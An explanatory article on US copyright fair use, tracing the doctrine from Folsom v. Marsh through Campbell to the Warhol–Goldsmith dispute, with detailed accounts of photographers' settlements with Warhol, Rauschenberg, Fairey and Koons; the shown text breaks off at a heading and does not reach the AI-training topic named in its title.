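# Andy Warhol's Orange Prince and Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith: fair use of photographs in art and payment for AI training material

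## US copyright, fair use and the idea of transformative use

In 1984 the magazine Vanity Fair paid the photographer Lynn Goldsmith $400 for permission to base an illustration on her portrait of the musician Prince. The magazine hired Andy Warhol, who made the illustration and 15 more works from the same photograph. After Prince died in 2016, the Andy Warhol Foundation for the Visual Arts charged the publisher Condé Nast $10,000 to print one of those works, an orange silkscreen known as Orange Prince, on a magazine cover, and Goldsmith received nothing. When she objected, the foundation sued for a ruling that it had not infringed her copyright. In *Andy Warhol Foundation for Visual Arts, Inc. v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the first of the four factors in the US fair use test favoured Goldsmith.

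### What a copyright owner controls

The US Constitution lets Congress give authors exclusive rights for a limited time to promote "the Progress of Science and useful Arts". Congress uses that power through the Copyright Act of 1976. Section 106 of the Act, *Exclusive rights in copyrighted works*, reserves to the copyright owner the separate rights to copy the work, prepare derivative works from it, distribute copies to the public and, for some kinds of work, perform or display it publicly.

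The first two matter most here. A derivative work is a new work based on an existing one. Congress gave examples in section 101, including translations, musical arrangements, film versions, abridgments and art reproductions, and added "any other form in which a work may be recast, transformed, or adapted". So a novelist controls the film of the novel, and a photographer controls, at least to begin with, a painting that someone makes from the photograph. Copyright does not cover facts or ideas. Goldsmith's right covered her own picture but not Prince's face, so any other photographer could take a portrait of him.

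Owners earn money from these rights by selling licences. A licence is permission to do something that would otherwise infringe, and the parties can make it as narrow as they like. Goldsmith's was an artist reference licence, which allows an artist to base a new image on a photograph, and it covered one illustration in one issue. The Supreme Court wrote in 2023 that fees for photographs and for works derived from them are "how photographers like Goldsmith make a living". An owner may also refuse to sell a licence at any price, with a few exceptions such as the compulsory licence that lets musicians record their own version of a released song without changing its basic melody.

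### The four factors

Congress made all of these rights subject to fair use, the defence that allows some copying without permission. Section 107 of the Act begins with examples of purposes that can qualify: criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship and research. They are only examples. A news report can infringe, and a use that appears nowhere on the list can be fair. To decide, a court considers four factors:

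1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or serves nonprofit education;
2. the nature of the copied work (a novel or a song gets stronger protection than a list of facts);
3. how much of the work the user took, and how important that part was to the whole;
4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the copied work, or on its value.

Congress did not assign weights to the four fair use factors. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music, Inc.* (1994), the Supreme Court told lower courts to weigh all four together in light of the purposes of copyright and to decide case by case. The Court also treated fair use as an affirmative defence, so the copier has the burden of proof, and missing evidence on an important point counts against the copier.

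A lot of money can depend on whether a use is fair, because the defence is all or nothing. A fair user needs no permission and owes no fee, but a user who loses a close case is still an infringer.

### From Folsom v. Marsh to Harper & Row

Judges developed fair use long before Congress wrote it into law. English courts applying the Statute of Anne, the copyright law of 1710, allowed "fair abridgements" of books, and American courts recognised a similar exception although the first US copyright act, in 1790, contained none. The American test goes back to *Folsom v. Marsh* (1841), in which the defendant had copied 353 pages of a twelve-volume biography of George Washington into his own two-volume work. Justice Joseph Story, sitting in the federal circuit court in Massachusetts, ruled against him. Story reasoned that a reviewer could quote at length for honest criticism, but that a writer who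 took the most important parts in order to replace the original was a pirate. He told courts to consider the nature and objects of the selections, the quantity and value of what was taken, and how far the use might "prejudice the sale, or diminish the profits, or supersede the objects" of the original.

The modern factors follow that sentence closely. When Congress put them into the 1976 Act, it intended to restate the fair use doctrine that judges already applied, "not to change, narrow, or enlarge it in any way". The old cases therefore still counted, and judges could keep developing the test.

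In the 1980s the courts developed fair use in a direction that looked bad for anyone who copied for money. In *Sony Corp. of America v. Universal City Studios* (1984), the Supreme Court allowed people to tape television programmes at home, but it also remarked that every commercial use is presumptively unfair. *Harper & Row, Publishers, Inc. v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), also a Supreme Court case, concerned an article in The Nation, a political magazine. In March 1979 an undisclosed source had given the magazine the unpublished manuscript of former President Gerald Ford's memoirs. An editor used it to write a short article on Ford's pardon of Richard Nixon, timed to appear before an article based on the book. The Nation took only about 300 words.

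The Nation lost anyway. The Supreme Court regarded the words it had quoted as "the heart of the book", the part most likely to make news and so the part that mattered when the publishers sold serial rights, as they had to Time. The Court also found that The Nation had meant to supplant the valuable right of first publication, and it separately counted the magazine's commercial purpose against it. It called the fourth factor "the single most important element of fair use".

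Copiers therefore knew that a commercial purpose counted against them under the first factor, but neither Congress nor the Court had explained what made a purpose count in their favor.

### Leval's article

Pierre Leval, a federal judge in New York, complained in *Toward a Fair Use Standard* (Harvard Law Review, 1990) that Congress had not defined the objectives of fair use. He proposed that the justification for copying should depend mainly on whether, and how far, the use is "transformative", meaning that it employs the borrowed material in a different manner or for a different purpose from the original. Merely repackaging the material does not qualify. Leval's examples of transformative use included criticising the quoted work, proving a fact and summarising an argument in order to rebut it, and he thought the category could also include parody, symbolism and "aesthetic declarations".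 If a use had some justification, a court still had to assess how strong it was and weigh it against the factors favouring the copyright owner.

Leval's article was ambiguous in a way that later mattered a great deal to artists. It dealt mostly with purpose, but it also described the value that a good use adds as "new information, new aesthetics, new insights and understandings". A silkscreen made from a photograph may look strikingly new and still serve the same purpose as the photograph, for example as a portrait in a magazine. An artist could defend such a picture by quoting the phrase about aesthetics, and a photographer could respond with the passages about purpose.

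### 2 Live Crew's "Pretty Woman"

The Supreme Court adopted Leval's term in *Campbell*. The music publisher Acuff-Rose owned the rights to "Oh, Pretty Woman", a 1964 ballad by Roy Orbison and William Dees. In 1989 Luther Campbell of the rap group 2 Live Crew wrote his own "Pretty Woman". The group's manager sent Acuff-Rose the lyrics and a recording, promised to credit the authors and offered to pay a fee. Acuff-Rose refused. The group released the song anyway, and the publisher sued almost a year later, after nearly a quarter of a million copies had been sold. 2 Live Crew won at trial but lost in the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, which relied on the remark about commercial uses in *Sony* and held that the group had taken the heart of the song.

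Justice David Souter, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, rejected the presumption that copying in a work made for sale is unfair. He reasoned that it would apply to nearly all the purposes Congress had listed, because people generally review books, report news and do research for money. Under the first factor, courts were to consider whether a new work was transformative or merely took the place of the original. A transformative work, in his definition, serves some additional purpose or differs in character, and it gives the borrowed material "new expression, meaning, or message". The more transformative a work is, he held, the less its commercial nature counts against fair use.

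To decide whether a rude rap version of a love song qualified, he distinguished parody from satire. For copyright purposes, a parodist uses parts of an earlier work to comment, at least in part, on that work, while a satirist ridicules society or its vices more generally. Parody "needs to mimic an original to make its point", because the audience must recognise the original to get the joke. Satire "can stand on its own two feet", so a satirist who borrows has to justify the borrowing. If the new work makes no comment on the old one, and the copier borrowed only to attract notice or to escape "the drudgery in working up something fresh", the case for fair use weakens and the commercial motive weighs more. Lawyers now use the term "targeting" for commenting on the copied work.

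2 Live Crew's song qualified as parody. The group kept Orbison's first line and bass riff but replaced a lonely man's daydream with taunts about a woman's hair, a demand for sex and relief that a baby was someone else's. Souter thought a listener could reasonably hear this as a comment on the original's naivety. He declined to say how good the comment was, because he thought judges should not act as critics. If the group had set lyrics about crooked politicians to the same riff, the song would have been satire, and the group would have needed another reason for using Orbison's music.

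Another reason to favour parody over satire is that parodists often cannot buy a licence. Few songwriters will sell permission to mock their own songs, as 2 Live Crew found. For the same reason, Souter held that copyright owners have no protected market for criticism of their work. The fourth factor covers harm from market substitution, where buyers take the new work in place of the original or a licensed version of it. It does not cover the harm when a parody ruins sales of the original by making people laugh at it. A satirist can usually get a licence more easily, because the satire is not aimed at the person selling it.

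Souter did not make targeting the original work an absolute requirement. In a footnote he allowed that satire, and parody aimed more loosely at the original, may be fair where there is little risk of market substitution. Justice Anthony Kennedy joined the opinion but wanted a firmer rule, under which a parody must target the original and courts would decide doubtful cases against the copier. He warned that musicians could present almost any modern remake as a comment on the naivety of the old version. The worry is fair, since Souter had found that 2 Live Crew was mocking the original's naivety. Kennedy was not convinced that the song was a legitimate parody.

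The Court did not declare the song a fair use. The publisher might also have sold licences for a rap version of "Oh, Pretty Woman" that did not mock the original, and another rap group had asked for one. Neither side had offered evidence on whether 2 Live Crew's record harmed that market. Because 2 Live Crew had the burden of proof, this lack of evidence prevented it from winning without a trial, and the Court sent the case back to the lower courts. But the group's offer to pay did not count against it. "If the use is otherwise fair," Souter wrote, "then no permission need be sought or granted."

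### The same word in two rules

*Campbell* left copyright law using the word "transform" for two opposite results. In section 101 Congress gave the owner control over any form in which someone has "transformed" the work. Section 107 does not use the word, but after 1994 courts applying the first fair use factor asked whether the copier's use was "transformative", and if it was, that weighed heavily in favour of excusing the copying.

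Most adaptations add something to the original. The director of a film based on a novel adds images, performances and music, and may change what the story means. If new expression or a new message were enough to win the first fair use factor, the director would have a strong argument for not paying the novelist, and the right to authorise derivative works would be worth much less. But if copyright owners controlled every adaptation, fair use would do little for anyone who makes new art from old. Congress made the derivative work right subject to fair use, so a work can be both a derivative and a fair use, and courts have to decide how much transformation makes a derivative work fair. Pictures made from photographs are among the hardest cases, because a painter who copies a photograph almost always changes its colour, texture and mood, often without commenting on the photograph.

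### What a winning owner can recover

A copyright owner who defeats a fair use defence can choose between two kinds of monetary award under section 504 of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* (2024). The first is the owner's actual damages, plus any profits from the infringement that the damages do not already cover. For a photographer, the damages may be no more than a lost licence fee. The profits can be larger, and the owner needs to prove only the infringer's gross revenue. The infringer must then prove its expenses and the share of the profit that came from anything other than the copied work. For the 2016 magazine cover, Goldsmith could have pointed to the $10,000 Condé Nast paid, and the foundation would have had to show how much of it was for Warhol's contribution rather than hers.

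Statutory damages are the alternative, for owners who registered their copyright in time. The court picks a sum it considers just, without the owner having to prove any loss:

| Finding about the infringer | Statutory damages per work |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary infringement | $750 to $30,000 |
| Wilful infringement (the owner must prove it) | up to $150,000 |
| Innocent infringement (the infringer must prove it) | as little as $200 |

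Congress last raised the main figures for statutory damages in 1999. Even the ordinary minimum of $750 per work is nearly twice what Vanity Fair paid Goldsmith in 1984. Courts award these damages per work, not per copy, so an infringer who prints one photograph a million times owes a single award, while one who copies a thousand separately owned photographs once each faces at least $750,000 in the ordinary case, and up to $150 million if the infringement was wilful. Courts must waive statutory damages for nonprofit libraries and schools whose staff made the copies in the reasonable belief that the use was fair, but artists, publishers and companies get no such waiver. The court may also order the loser to pay the winner's legal fees, which in a small case can exceed the damages.

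Copyright owners can also ask for an injunction, an order to stop using the work, but a court does not have to grant one. In *Campbell*, Souter cited Leval's view that courts should stop most infringers because they are simple pirates, but that a copier with a reasonable claim to fair use is in a different position because the public may have an interest in seeing the new work. In such a case, the court can award damages and leave the work in circulation, which amounts to a licence at a price the court sets.

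## How artists paid photographers, or did not, from the 1960s

In the decades before Goldsmith's case, artists and photographers mostly decided between themselves what an artist would pay to use a photograph. A photographer who found her picture in a painting could sue and settle, and a magazine that wanted a drawing based on a photograph could buy permission in advance. Many photographers whose pictures artists used received nothing. Lawyers in the Prince dispute later treated this history as evidence of what artists normally owed, so it matters who paid, how much, and whether they had to.

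### Painting from photographs

Painters began to work from photographs soon after photography appeared in 1839. *What the Warhol Court Got Wrong* (Silbey and Subotnik, 2024) gives three examples of illustrators who did so. Henri de Toulouse-Lautrec asked friends to take pictures for him. Alphonse Mucha photographed his own models in costume, and for one poster he drew a grid on the print to help him copy it. Norman Rockwell directed hired photographers, sometimes for as many as a hundred shots per painting, and then traced the results. Silbey and Subotnik, both law professors, read this as a tradition in which the finished picture belonged wholly to the illustrator. But the photographer in each example was a friend, an employee or the artist himself, so none of the three illustrators had to find out what a stranger would charge.

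In the early 1960s Warhol worked mostly from strangers' pictures, which he cut out of magazines or took from the publicity stills that film studios handed out to promote their stars. Critics now use the term appropriation art for work that reuses existing images or objects, sometimes with little change. The artist usually wants the audience to recognise the source. Neil Printz, who edited the catalogue of Warhol's complete works, said in written evidence for the Warhol Foundation that Marilyn Monroe's face, in the studio still Warhol chose, was "already a commodity", like a soup can.

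Sedlik, a portrait photographer who had been Goldsmith's expert witness in the trial court, quoted that passage to the Supreme Court in his *Brief of Amicus Curiae Jeffrey Sedlik* (2022) as proof that Warhol saw celebrity portraits as "empty vessels". He listed the choices of light, lens, pose and moment that portrait photographers make, and argued that Warhol had built his empire partly on other people's work.

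Warhol's technique put more of the photograph into the painting than drawing from it would have. Art for Change's *Smackdown! Supreme Court vs. Andy Warhol*, a blog post by a working artist who calls Warhol a plagiarist, describes the process clearly. Warhol copied the photograph onto high-contrast film, which dropped the grey tones, and turned the image into a pattern of dots. He used the dots to make a stencil on a screen coated with light-sensitive emulsion, then pushed paint through the stencil over areas of flat colour. The pose, the camera angle and the darker shadows therefore came through largely intact, although Warhol often cropped the picture first.

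Warhol based his Marilyn Monroe pictures on a photograph that Gene Korman took in 1953 to promote the film *Niagara*. According to Art for a Change, Warhol neither asked Korman nor paid him, and Korman's estate got nothing when Christie's sold one of the pictures for $195 million in 2022. That price is a poor measure of what anyone owed Korman, because US law gives artists no general share of resales, and the Warhol Foundation had no claim to a share either. Since Korman was working on a studio's publicity, any right to charge for the photograph in the 1960s probably belonged to the studio.

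### Patricia Caulfield's hibiscus blossoms

In June 1964, Modern Photography magazine printed a photograph of hibiscus blossoms that its executive editor, Patricia Caulfield, had taken at a restaurant in Barbados. The photograph illustrated an article on a Kodak system for processing colour film at home, according to PetaPixel's *Nature Photographer Who Sued Andy Warhol Over Her Photo of Flowers Dies*.

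Warhol first called the magazine to try to buy Patricia Caulfield's photograph, but he felt that the price was too high, according to Sandomir's obituary of her in the New York Times, *Patricia Caulfield, who battled Warhol over use of her photograph, dies* (2023). Sandomir did not give the price. Caulfield alleged in her lawsuit that Warhol then clipped the picture from the magazine, cropped it and made silkscreen paintings from it. The Leo Castelli Gallery in Manhattan first showed the series, *Flowers*, in November 1964. Caulfield's sister told Sandomir that the paintings "sold like crazy", although Warhol had not expected much from them.

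Caulfield sued in November 1966 and the case was settled, but accounts of the terms differ. Sandomir reported that Warhol made two new *Flowers* paintings for her, which the Castelli gallery would sell for $6,000, and agreed to pay her 25% of the royalties from a portfolio of *Flowers* prints. *Andy Warhol's Flower Paintings* (Comenas, 2006) reported that she turned down two sets of the print portfolio and then settled for cash. According to Art for a Change, she won the case and received $6,000, guaranteed royalties on future sales and a promise that later descriptions of *Flowers* would credit her photograph.

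That last account is wrong about a court victory, because the case was settled. The other two may describe the same deal at different stages, if Caulfield first refused the portfolios and then accepted paintings that the gallery would turn into cash for her. Sandomir's version is probably the best of the three because it is the most specific and he had spoken to her sister, though he was writing almost 57 years after the suit.

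If he was right, Warhol eventually gave Caulfield a continuing share of the income from the prints, which is close to what a licensor gets. But Sandomir mentioned no share in the paintings that had already sold. Warhol's phone call in 1964 also counts against the view that artists of the time simply assumed such pictures were free, because he knew that the photograph was for sale and used it after declining to pay.

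### Other photographers' claims

Caulfield was not alone. Sedlik, citing Goldsmith's own lawyers, put the number of lawsuits over Warhol's use of photographs in the 1960s at three.

Charles Moore also had a claim. On 3 May 1963 he photographed police dogs and fire hoses attacking civil rights protesters in Birmingham, Alabama, and Life magazine printed three of his dog pictures two weeks later. According to a sale essay by the auction house Christie's, Warhol took the pictures straight from Life for *Race Riot*, a group of ten silkscreen paintings from 1963 and 1964. It is unclear what Moore got for his claim, if anything.

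*Race Riot* would have made a better test of fair use than *Flowers*. The essayist at Christie's argued that Warhol was exploring how repetition makes shocking news pictures less shocking. A lawyer today could argue that the work therefore commented on press photographs, including Moore's, and that this gave Warhol a reason to copy them instead of painting the scene from imagination. Warhol's own explanation would have given this argument little support, since he said only that the Life feature had "caught my eye".

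Henri Dauman, who took pictures for Life, waited much longer. Warhol had used his photograph of Jacqueline Kennedy, veiled at her husband's funeral, in *Sixteen Jackies* (1964), along with other pictures of the funeral from the magazine. According to Art for a Change, a hostile blog, Dauman discovered this in 1996, when he read in the New York Times that a *Sixteen Jackies* had sold for $418,000 and saw it reproduced beside the article. He and Life's publisher, Time Inc., sued Warhol's estate, the Warhol Museum and the Warhol Foundation. The parties settled for an undisclosed sum. The blog quotes an unnamed lawyer close to the case who put it at "several hundred thousand dollars". If that second-hand figure is roughly right, Dauman and Time got many times what Caulfield had. By then Warhol's prices had risen enormously, and Jeff Koons had lost to a photographer in court.

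Robert Rauschenberg combined press photographs with paint and fabric. Morton Beebe recognised his photograph of a diver in Rauschenberg's print *Pull* (1974) and sued, and they settled in 1980. Legal writers usually report that Beebe received $3,000, a copy of *Pull* and a promise that Rauschenberg would credit him when exhibiting the work. Rauschenberg did not concede that he had infringed. The Robert Rauschenberg Foundation (2022) joined the foundation of the Pop artist Roy Lichtenstein in a brief supporting the Warhol Foundation at the Supreme Court.

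The best known of these settlements is Shepard Fairey's. In 2008 Fairey made his "Hope" poster of Barack Obama from a photograph that Mannie Garcia took for the Associated Press. When the AP demanded payment, Fairey sued first, asking for a ruling that the poster was a fair use, much as the Warhol Foundation would do with Goldsmith. He then admitted that he had lied about which photograph he used and had tried to hide the evidence. He and the AP settled in January 2011. Fairey agreed to get a licence before using another AP photograph, and the two sides agreed to share the rights to make "Hope" merchandise and kept the money terms confidential. Neither side gave up its view of the law. Fairey's lies had badly weakened his position by then, so the settlement is poor evidence of who would have won on fair use.

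### Warhol's later sources

Comenas quotes Gerard Malanga, who worked with Warhol on the silkscreens, as saying that the lawsuits made Warhol realise he had to be "very careful about appropriating" for fear of another suit, and that he took up photography "out of necessity". Warhol later photographed many of his portrait sitters himself with a Polaroid camera, which gave him source images that nobody else could claim.

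The Supreme Court noted in 2023 that Warhol had also "paid to license photographs for some of his artistic renditions", and used this as evidence that such licences are a normal part of the photography business. The ArtsJournal article *New Art Is Gradually Becoming Less Appropriate(d)* described Rauschenberg, Warhol and Koons as artists who "may have begun as copyright outlaws" but came to think that securing rights was worth the trouble.

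An artist who has been sued may start paying to avoid another lawsuit, whatever he thinks the law requires, and Malanga's account fits that explanation. Warhol also had other reasons to take his own pictures, since photography became an art form for him as well as a source for paintings. The change was not complete. In 1984 Vanity Fair, not Warhol, obtained Goldsmith's permission, and Silbey and Subotnik point out that nobody knows whether Warhol was aware of its terms when he made the extra Prince pictures.

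### The trade in artist reference licences

By the time of the Prince lawsuit, photographers had a standard name, "artist reference licence", for what Vanity Fair had bought. The PLUS Coalition, a standards body for image licensing that Sedlik co-founded in 2004, includes the term in its glossary. Sedlik told the Court that such licences had been in broad use for decades.

An artist can buy an artist reference licence from the photographer or from a picture agency. The Digital Media Licensing Association, a trade body whose members include Getty Images and Shutterstock, reported in its brief for Goldsmith that 85% of the members who answered a recent survey license pictures for artist's reference. It did not say how many had answered, how often they sold such licences or what they charged. It also pointed out that the big agencies' standard agreements allow customers to alter the pictures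 they license. An illustrator who pays an ordinary stock fee may therefore get the right to work from the picture without buying a separate artist reference licence.

Prices are hard to find. Goldsmith's $400 is the one usually cited, and Sedlik gave none for his own licences. The most useful evidence comes from Rick Friedman, a photojournalist whom Silbey and Subotnik interviewed. He recalled that the Wall Street Journal used to hire photographers at a magazine day rate to take the pictures behind its dot-drawn portraits. Another well-known publication, he said, put drawings of photographs on its cover and paid the photographer the same as if the photograph itself had run. So at least some publications paid as much for a photograph used only as a reference as for one they printed, which makes sense if the drawing does the same job as the photograph.

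Licence terms vary with the seller. A licence can limit the number of uses, the publication and the period, and it can require a credit. Goldsmith's required one and doubled the fee if it was omitted. Sedlik has licensed his 1989 portrait of Miles Davis to the French city of Joué-lès-Tours for a statue and to a tattooist on the East Coast. He told the Court that reference licences are "not hard to obtain" and that photographers and agencies are nearly always willing to grant them because they depend on the income.

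In the same brief, however, Sedlik explained that he asks detailed questions about the new work's message and refuses a licence if he does not approve. His example was a rock band that had used another artist's drawing of a screaming face in an anti-religious stage video. He wrote that he would never have allowed such a use of his portraits of Davis or B.B. King. A licence is easy to get, then, for an artist whose message the photographer likes. Souter had made this point about parody in *Campbell*, and Sedlik's brief suggests that the problem can extend to uses that do not criticise the photograph.

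Sedlik was more persuasive on why photographers need the income. A photograph rarely earns what a hit song does, and he tells his students that the first payment for a picture should lead to at least twenty more. Photographers also have no equivalent of ASCAP, the society that collects fees for songwriters. Most infringements are small and scattered across the internet, so a photographer has to find them one by one and usually decides a lawsuit is not worthwhile. Sedlik collected a page of unlicensed versions of the Davis portrait, some of which took him hours to find.

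### How good was the evidence?

It mattered to the legal argument whether reference licences are common, because a copier who avoids a fee that others usually pay looks more like someone taking a substitute for the original. The Supreme Court cited evidence, which the court of appeals had called "uncontroverted", that photographers "generally license others to create stylized derivatives of their work".

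Silbey and Subotnik checked that evidence and found that the excerpt before the Court came from an expert report by Sedlik. The excerpt covered existing markets such as book covers and product packaging, and did not mention artist references. Goldsmith had testified that, apart from the Vanity Fair deal, she did not know whether she or her company had ever licensed any of her Prince photographs as artist references.

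The picture agencies' brief helps less than it seems to, because its claim that a robust market for such uses had existed for decades cites the same expert report. Sedlik's own brief is much more specific about reference licences, but he filed it at the Supreme Court, long after the stage at which the foundation's lawyers could have questioned him on it. Much of the case for a thriving market therefore depended on one man's expertise and a survey that gave a percentage without publishing the numbers behind it.

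Silbey and Subotnik also overstate their case a little. Goldsmith's testimony concerned only her pictures of Prince, and a photographer who cannot remember licensing those for reference may have licensed many others. The survey has gaps, but it suggests that agencies do sell such licences. The evidence does not establish how often artists buy them, or whether artists who work for galleries buy them at all.

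### What photographers said they minded

Silbey and Subotnik's better evidence comes from interviews with working photographers, which they had conducted with an economist for an earlier project on copyright. The interviews they quote date from 2016 to 2018. They chose photographers whose genres and business models varied as much as possible, and looked for attitudes that recurred. Many of the photographers appear under pseudonyms. The interviews can show the range of opinion in the profession but not how common each view is, and Silbey and Subotnik do not claim that their sample is representative.

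To learn where photographers drew the line, the interviewers asked whether Fairey should have had permission for the "Hope" poster. The answers were surprisingly relaxed. Martha, a photojournalist, said she would have been flattered and that a little credit would have been enough. Alison Campbell would be "livid" to see her work on the right-wing site Breitbart, but did not mind someone painting from it. Michael Grecco, who runs a business that pursues infringers for other photographers, said he would have given Fairey permission if he had asked. Others were stricter, including Craig Dale, who objected to anyone presenting his portrait of a person as their own original work.

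From such answers Silbey and Subotnik extracted three situations in which photographers expect to be asked and paid:

- someone sells an exact or nearly exact copy of the picture;
- the user, or the use, is morally repugnant to the photographer;
- the user is a large company that regularly licenses images and can afford to pay.

Photographers usually did not object when artists made something recognisably their own. They were often happy with new works "inspired by" theirs even when copyright law would have let them object. Objections based on dislike of the people using the photographs have little to do with copyright, and a law that followed them would let photographers censor those people.

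The evidence from the interviews is mixed. A photographer called James did not object to someone restaging his photograph, even to sell it. When the interviewers asked about a painting of the photograph, he answered, "There we have a problem." Silbey and Subotnik assume he meant a near-exact copy, but he did not say so. Noreen, another photojournalist, had sued a painter over a photorealistic version of her picture, and settled for money and a promise to name her photograph as the reference if he exhibited the painting again. Linda complained that people who used her work without paying were "not generating more work for photographers". Silbey and Subotnik also accept that Friedman's drawings for magazines lend some support to the Court's description of the trade.

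They conclude that buying a photograph "for artist reference" gives an artist access to it and permission to start working, but does not by itself make the result a derivative work. A court would still have to look at the two pictures. This conclusion is well supported as an account of what photographers tolerate, but less secure as an account of Vanity Fair's purchase, because the photographers were talking about artists in general and not about an invoice that limited the use to one illustration in one issue.

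### What the bargains prove

None of the settlements decided whether the copying was fair use. Caulfield sued a decade before Congress wrote fair use into the statute, and no judge ruled on whether Warhol had that defence. People settle for many reasons, including legal fees, embarrassment and fear of a large award. The photographers who settled were also those who noticed the copying and could afford a lawyer. Some others never found out, and some, like Martha, might not have minded.

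Paid licences are a little more informative, but they have a similar weakness, because an artist may pay for permission that the law does not require. 2 Live Crew, for example, offered a fee for a song that it could parody without permission if the parody was fair. In *Harper & Row*, the Supreme Court treated profiting "without paying the customary price" as a factor against fair use. Silbey and Subotnik ask which use that price is for. The fee magazines pay for cover illustrations is weak evidence of what a painter owes for a canvas in a gallery.

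The two sides disagreed less about magazine covers than their arguments suggest. The American Society of Media Photographers (2022), which filed a brief for Goldsmith with other photographers' groups and Getty Images, conceded that selling Warhol's pictures as pop art might have little effect on the market for the original portrait, but added that a court would still have to consider the market for photographs as source material. Its main complaint was that the foundation had competed with Goldsmith by licensing the picture to a magazine. Silbey and Subotnik, who think Warhol's Prince pictures lawful, wrote that Condé Nast should probably have paid Goldsmith for the 2016 cover, because it regularly bought photographs and had bought only a single use in 1984. They would have treated the failure to pay as a breach of contract, not as copyright infringement.

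Photographers could point to settlements over paintings sold through galleries, but there was no established custom of paying. Artists and photographers could leave open whether artists owed payment as long as both sides preferred a private deal, but in the late 1980s Jeff Koons chose to fight in court.

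## Appropriation artists in court, 1992 to 2016

The Second Circuit is the federal appeals court for New York, so its view of fair use governed most of the US galleries and auction houses that sold appropriation art. In 1992 it ruled against Jeff Koons over a sculpture he had copied from a photograph. In 2013 it accepted a fair use defence from Richard Prince, a painter who admitted he had not set out to comment on the photographs he used.

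### Koons and the puppies

In 1980 Jim Scanlon hired the Californian photographer Art Rogers to photograph his eight new German shepherd puppies. Rogers thought the dogs alone would not work, so he posed Scanlon and his wife on a bench with the puppies in their arms. The Scanlons paid $200 for their prints. Rogers kept the copyright to the picture, called "Puppies", and continued to earn money from it. In 1984 he licensed it to Museum Graphics, which printed about 10,000 notecards of it.

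Koons bought one of the cards in a tourist shop in 1987, while he was preparing a show of 20 sculptures called "Banality". He tore off Rogers' copyright notice and sent the card to a woodcarving studio in northern Italy with orders to copy it. His notes asked for the woman's big smile, the man's slight lean and the variation in the puppies' fur, "as per photo". The photograph was black and white, but Koons had the sculpture painted, with blue puppies, and he gave the puppies bulbous noses and put flowers in the couple's hair. Collectors bought three of the four copies for a total of $367,000. Rogers found out when a friend of Scanlon's saw *String of Puppies* in the Los Angeles Times in 1989 and took it for a coloured version of the photograph.

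In *Rogers v. Koons*, Koons argued that he was commenting both on the image and on the society that mass-produced such images. Judge Richard Cardamone (1992) accepted that artists of Koons's school had this aim. But he required a parody to target the copied work at least in part, and he could not see that Koons had targeted the photograph. Without that requirement, he reasoned, any copier could claim a higher artistic purpose and fair use would have no practical limit.

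The other factors went against Koons too. He had copied nearly the whole picture to make expensive art for sale, and the torn-off notice suggested bad faith. On market harm, Cardamone thought that another sculptor might have paid Rogers for the right to make a version of "Puppies", a reasonable guess since Rogers was already selling other licences for the picture. The court upheld the injunction and sent the case back for the trial court to calculate how much Koons owed. Koons could keep any profit that he proved came solely from his own standing in the art world. The court also upheld a contempt finding against him for shipping the fourth copy to Germany nine days after the trial judge ordered him to hand it over.

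Koons lost two more suits over "Banality" sculptures in 1993. A year later, *Campbell* removed the presumption against commercial copying that Cardamone had partly relied on, but satirists like Koons still had to justify their borrowing.

### Blanch and the missing market

In a later case, Koons had an explanation ready for his copying. In 2000 Deutsche Bank and the Guggenheim commissioned seven paintings from him for their joint exhibition space in Berlin. He scanned pictures from magazines and advertisements, arranged them on a computer over landscapes, and had assistants paint the results on canvases ten feet by fourteen. For one painting, *Niagara*, he took a pair of legs from a photograph by Andrea Blanch in the August 2000 issue of *Allure*. In her picture, a woman in an aeroplane cabin rests her feet, in glittery Gucci sandals, on a man's lap. Koons removed the cabin and the man, turned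 the legs to hang downwards, added a heel and changed the colours. He set them beside three other pairs of legs, above a brownie, doughnuts, pastries and Niagara Falls.

Allure had paid Blanch $750. Koons said he netted $126,877 from *Niagara*. Blanch saw the painting at the Guggenheim in New York in 2002 and later sued Koons, the bank and the museum. All three won in the trial court and on appeal.

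In *Blanch v. Koons* (2006), Judge Robert Sack found Koons's use of a magazine photograph transformative because the artists' sworn statements showed different purposes. Blanch had wanted to give her picture an erotic feel, while Koons wanted viewers to think about how the mass media shape their appetites. Sack did not think that turning the photograph into a museum painting was enough by itself. He classed the painting as satire because its target was glossy fashion photography in general and not this photograph, so he asked whether Koons had "a genuine creative rationale" for borrowing the image or merely wanted attention or a short cut. Koons had sworn that he needed an existing picture so that viewers would recognise the type, and he compared this to quoting instead of paraphrasing. Blanch did not contradict him, and the court accepted his account.

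Koons had made a similar argument in 1992, that the notecard was a typical, commonplace and familiar image, and it had failed. By 2006 the court was more willing to accept this as a reason for borrowing an image. Koons had also copied much less this time. Sack pointed out that, by Blanch's own account, her main creative choices were the aeroplane cabin and the man's lap, neither of which appears in *Niagara*.

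Blanch's evidence on the fourth factor hurt her case even more. Under *Campbell*, harm to the market for derivative works counts only for the kinds that creators "would in general develop or license others to develop". Blanch testified that she had not published or licensed the picture since it appeared in Allure, and that Koons had not harmed her career, upset any of her plans or reduced the picture's value. She did not claim that she had ever licensed any of her photographs for use in another artist's work.

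The only loss left was the fee that Koons himself had not paid. Sack thought it circular to count that fee, because the court would have to decide that Koons owed Blanch the money before it could find that he had cost her anything. Every fair user avoids a fee, so if an unpaid fee were enough to prove market harm, the fourth factor would favour the owner in every case. A photographer with a licensing business can answer this circularity objection by pointing to other artists who pay for the same kind of use.

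Sack did not require a copyright owner to be already doing business in the market concerned. The Second Circuit had earlier ruled for the owners of the television comedy Seinfeld against a publisher of Seinfeld quiz books, although the owners had shown little interest in that market. But nothing in Blanch's case suggested that there was a market for uses like Koons's that she could enter, "even if she dearly wanted to". Evidence that other photographers sold reference licences to painters might have helped her, although she would still have had to overcome the court's view of the first factor.

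Judge Robert Katzmann agreed with the result but thought that Sack had written too broadly. He pointed out that Rogers, unlike Blanch, had earned considerable revenue from licensing. He also questioned the majority's decision to discount the commercial nature of Koons's use, since the statute refers to commercial purpose but not to transformation.

### Prince offers no explanation

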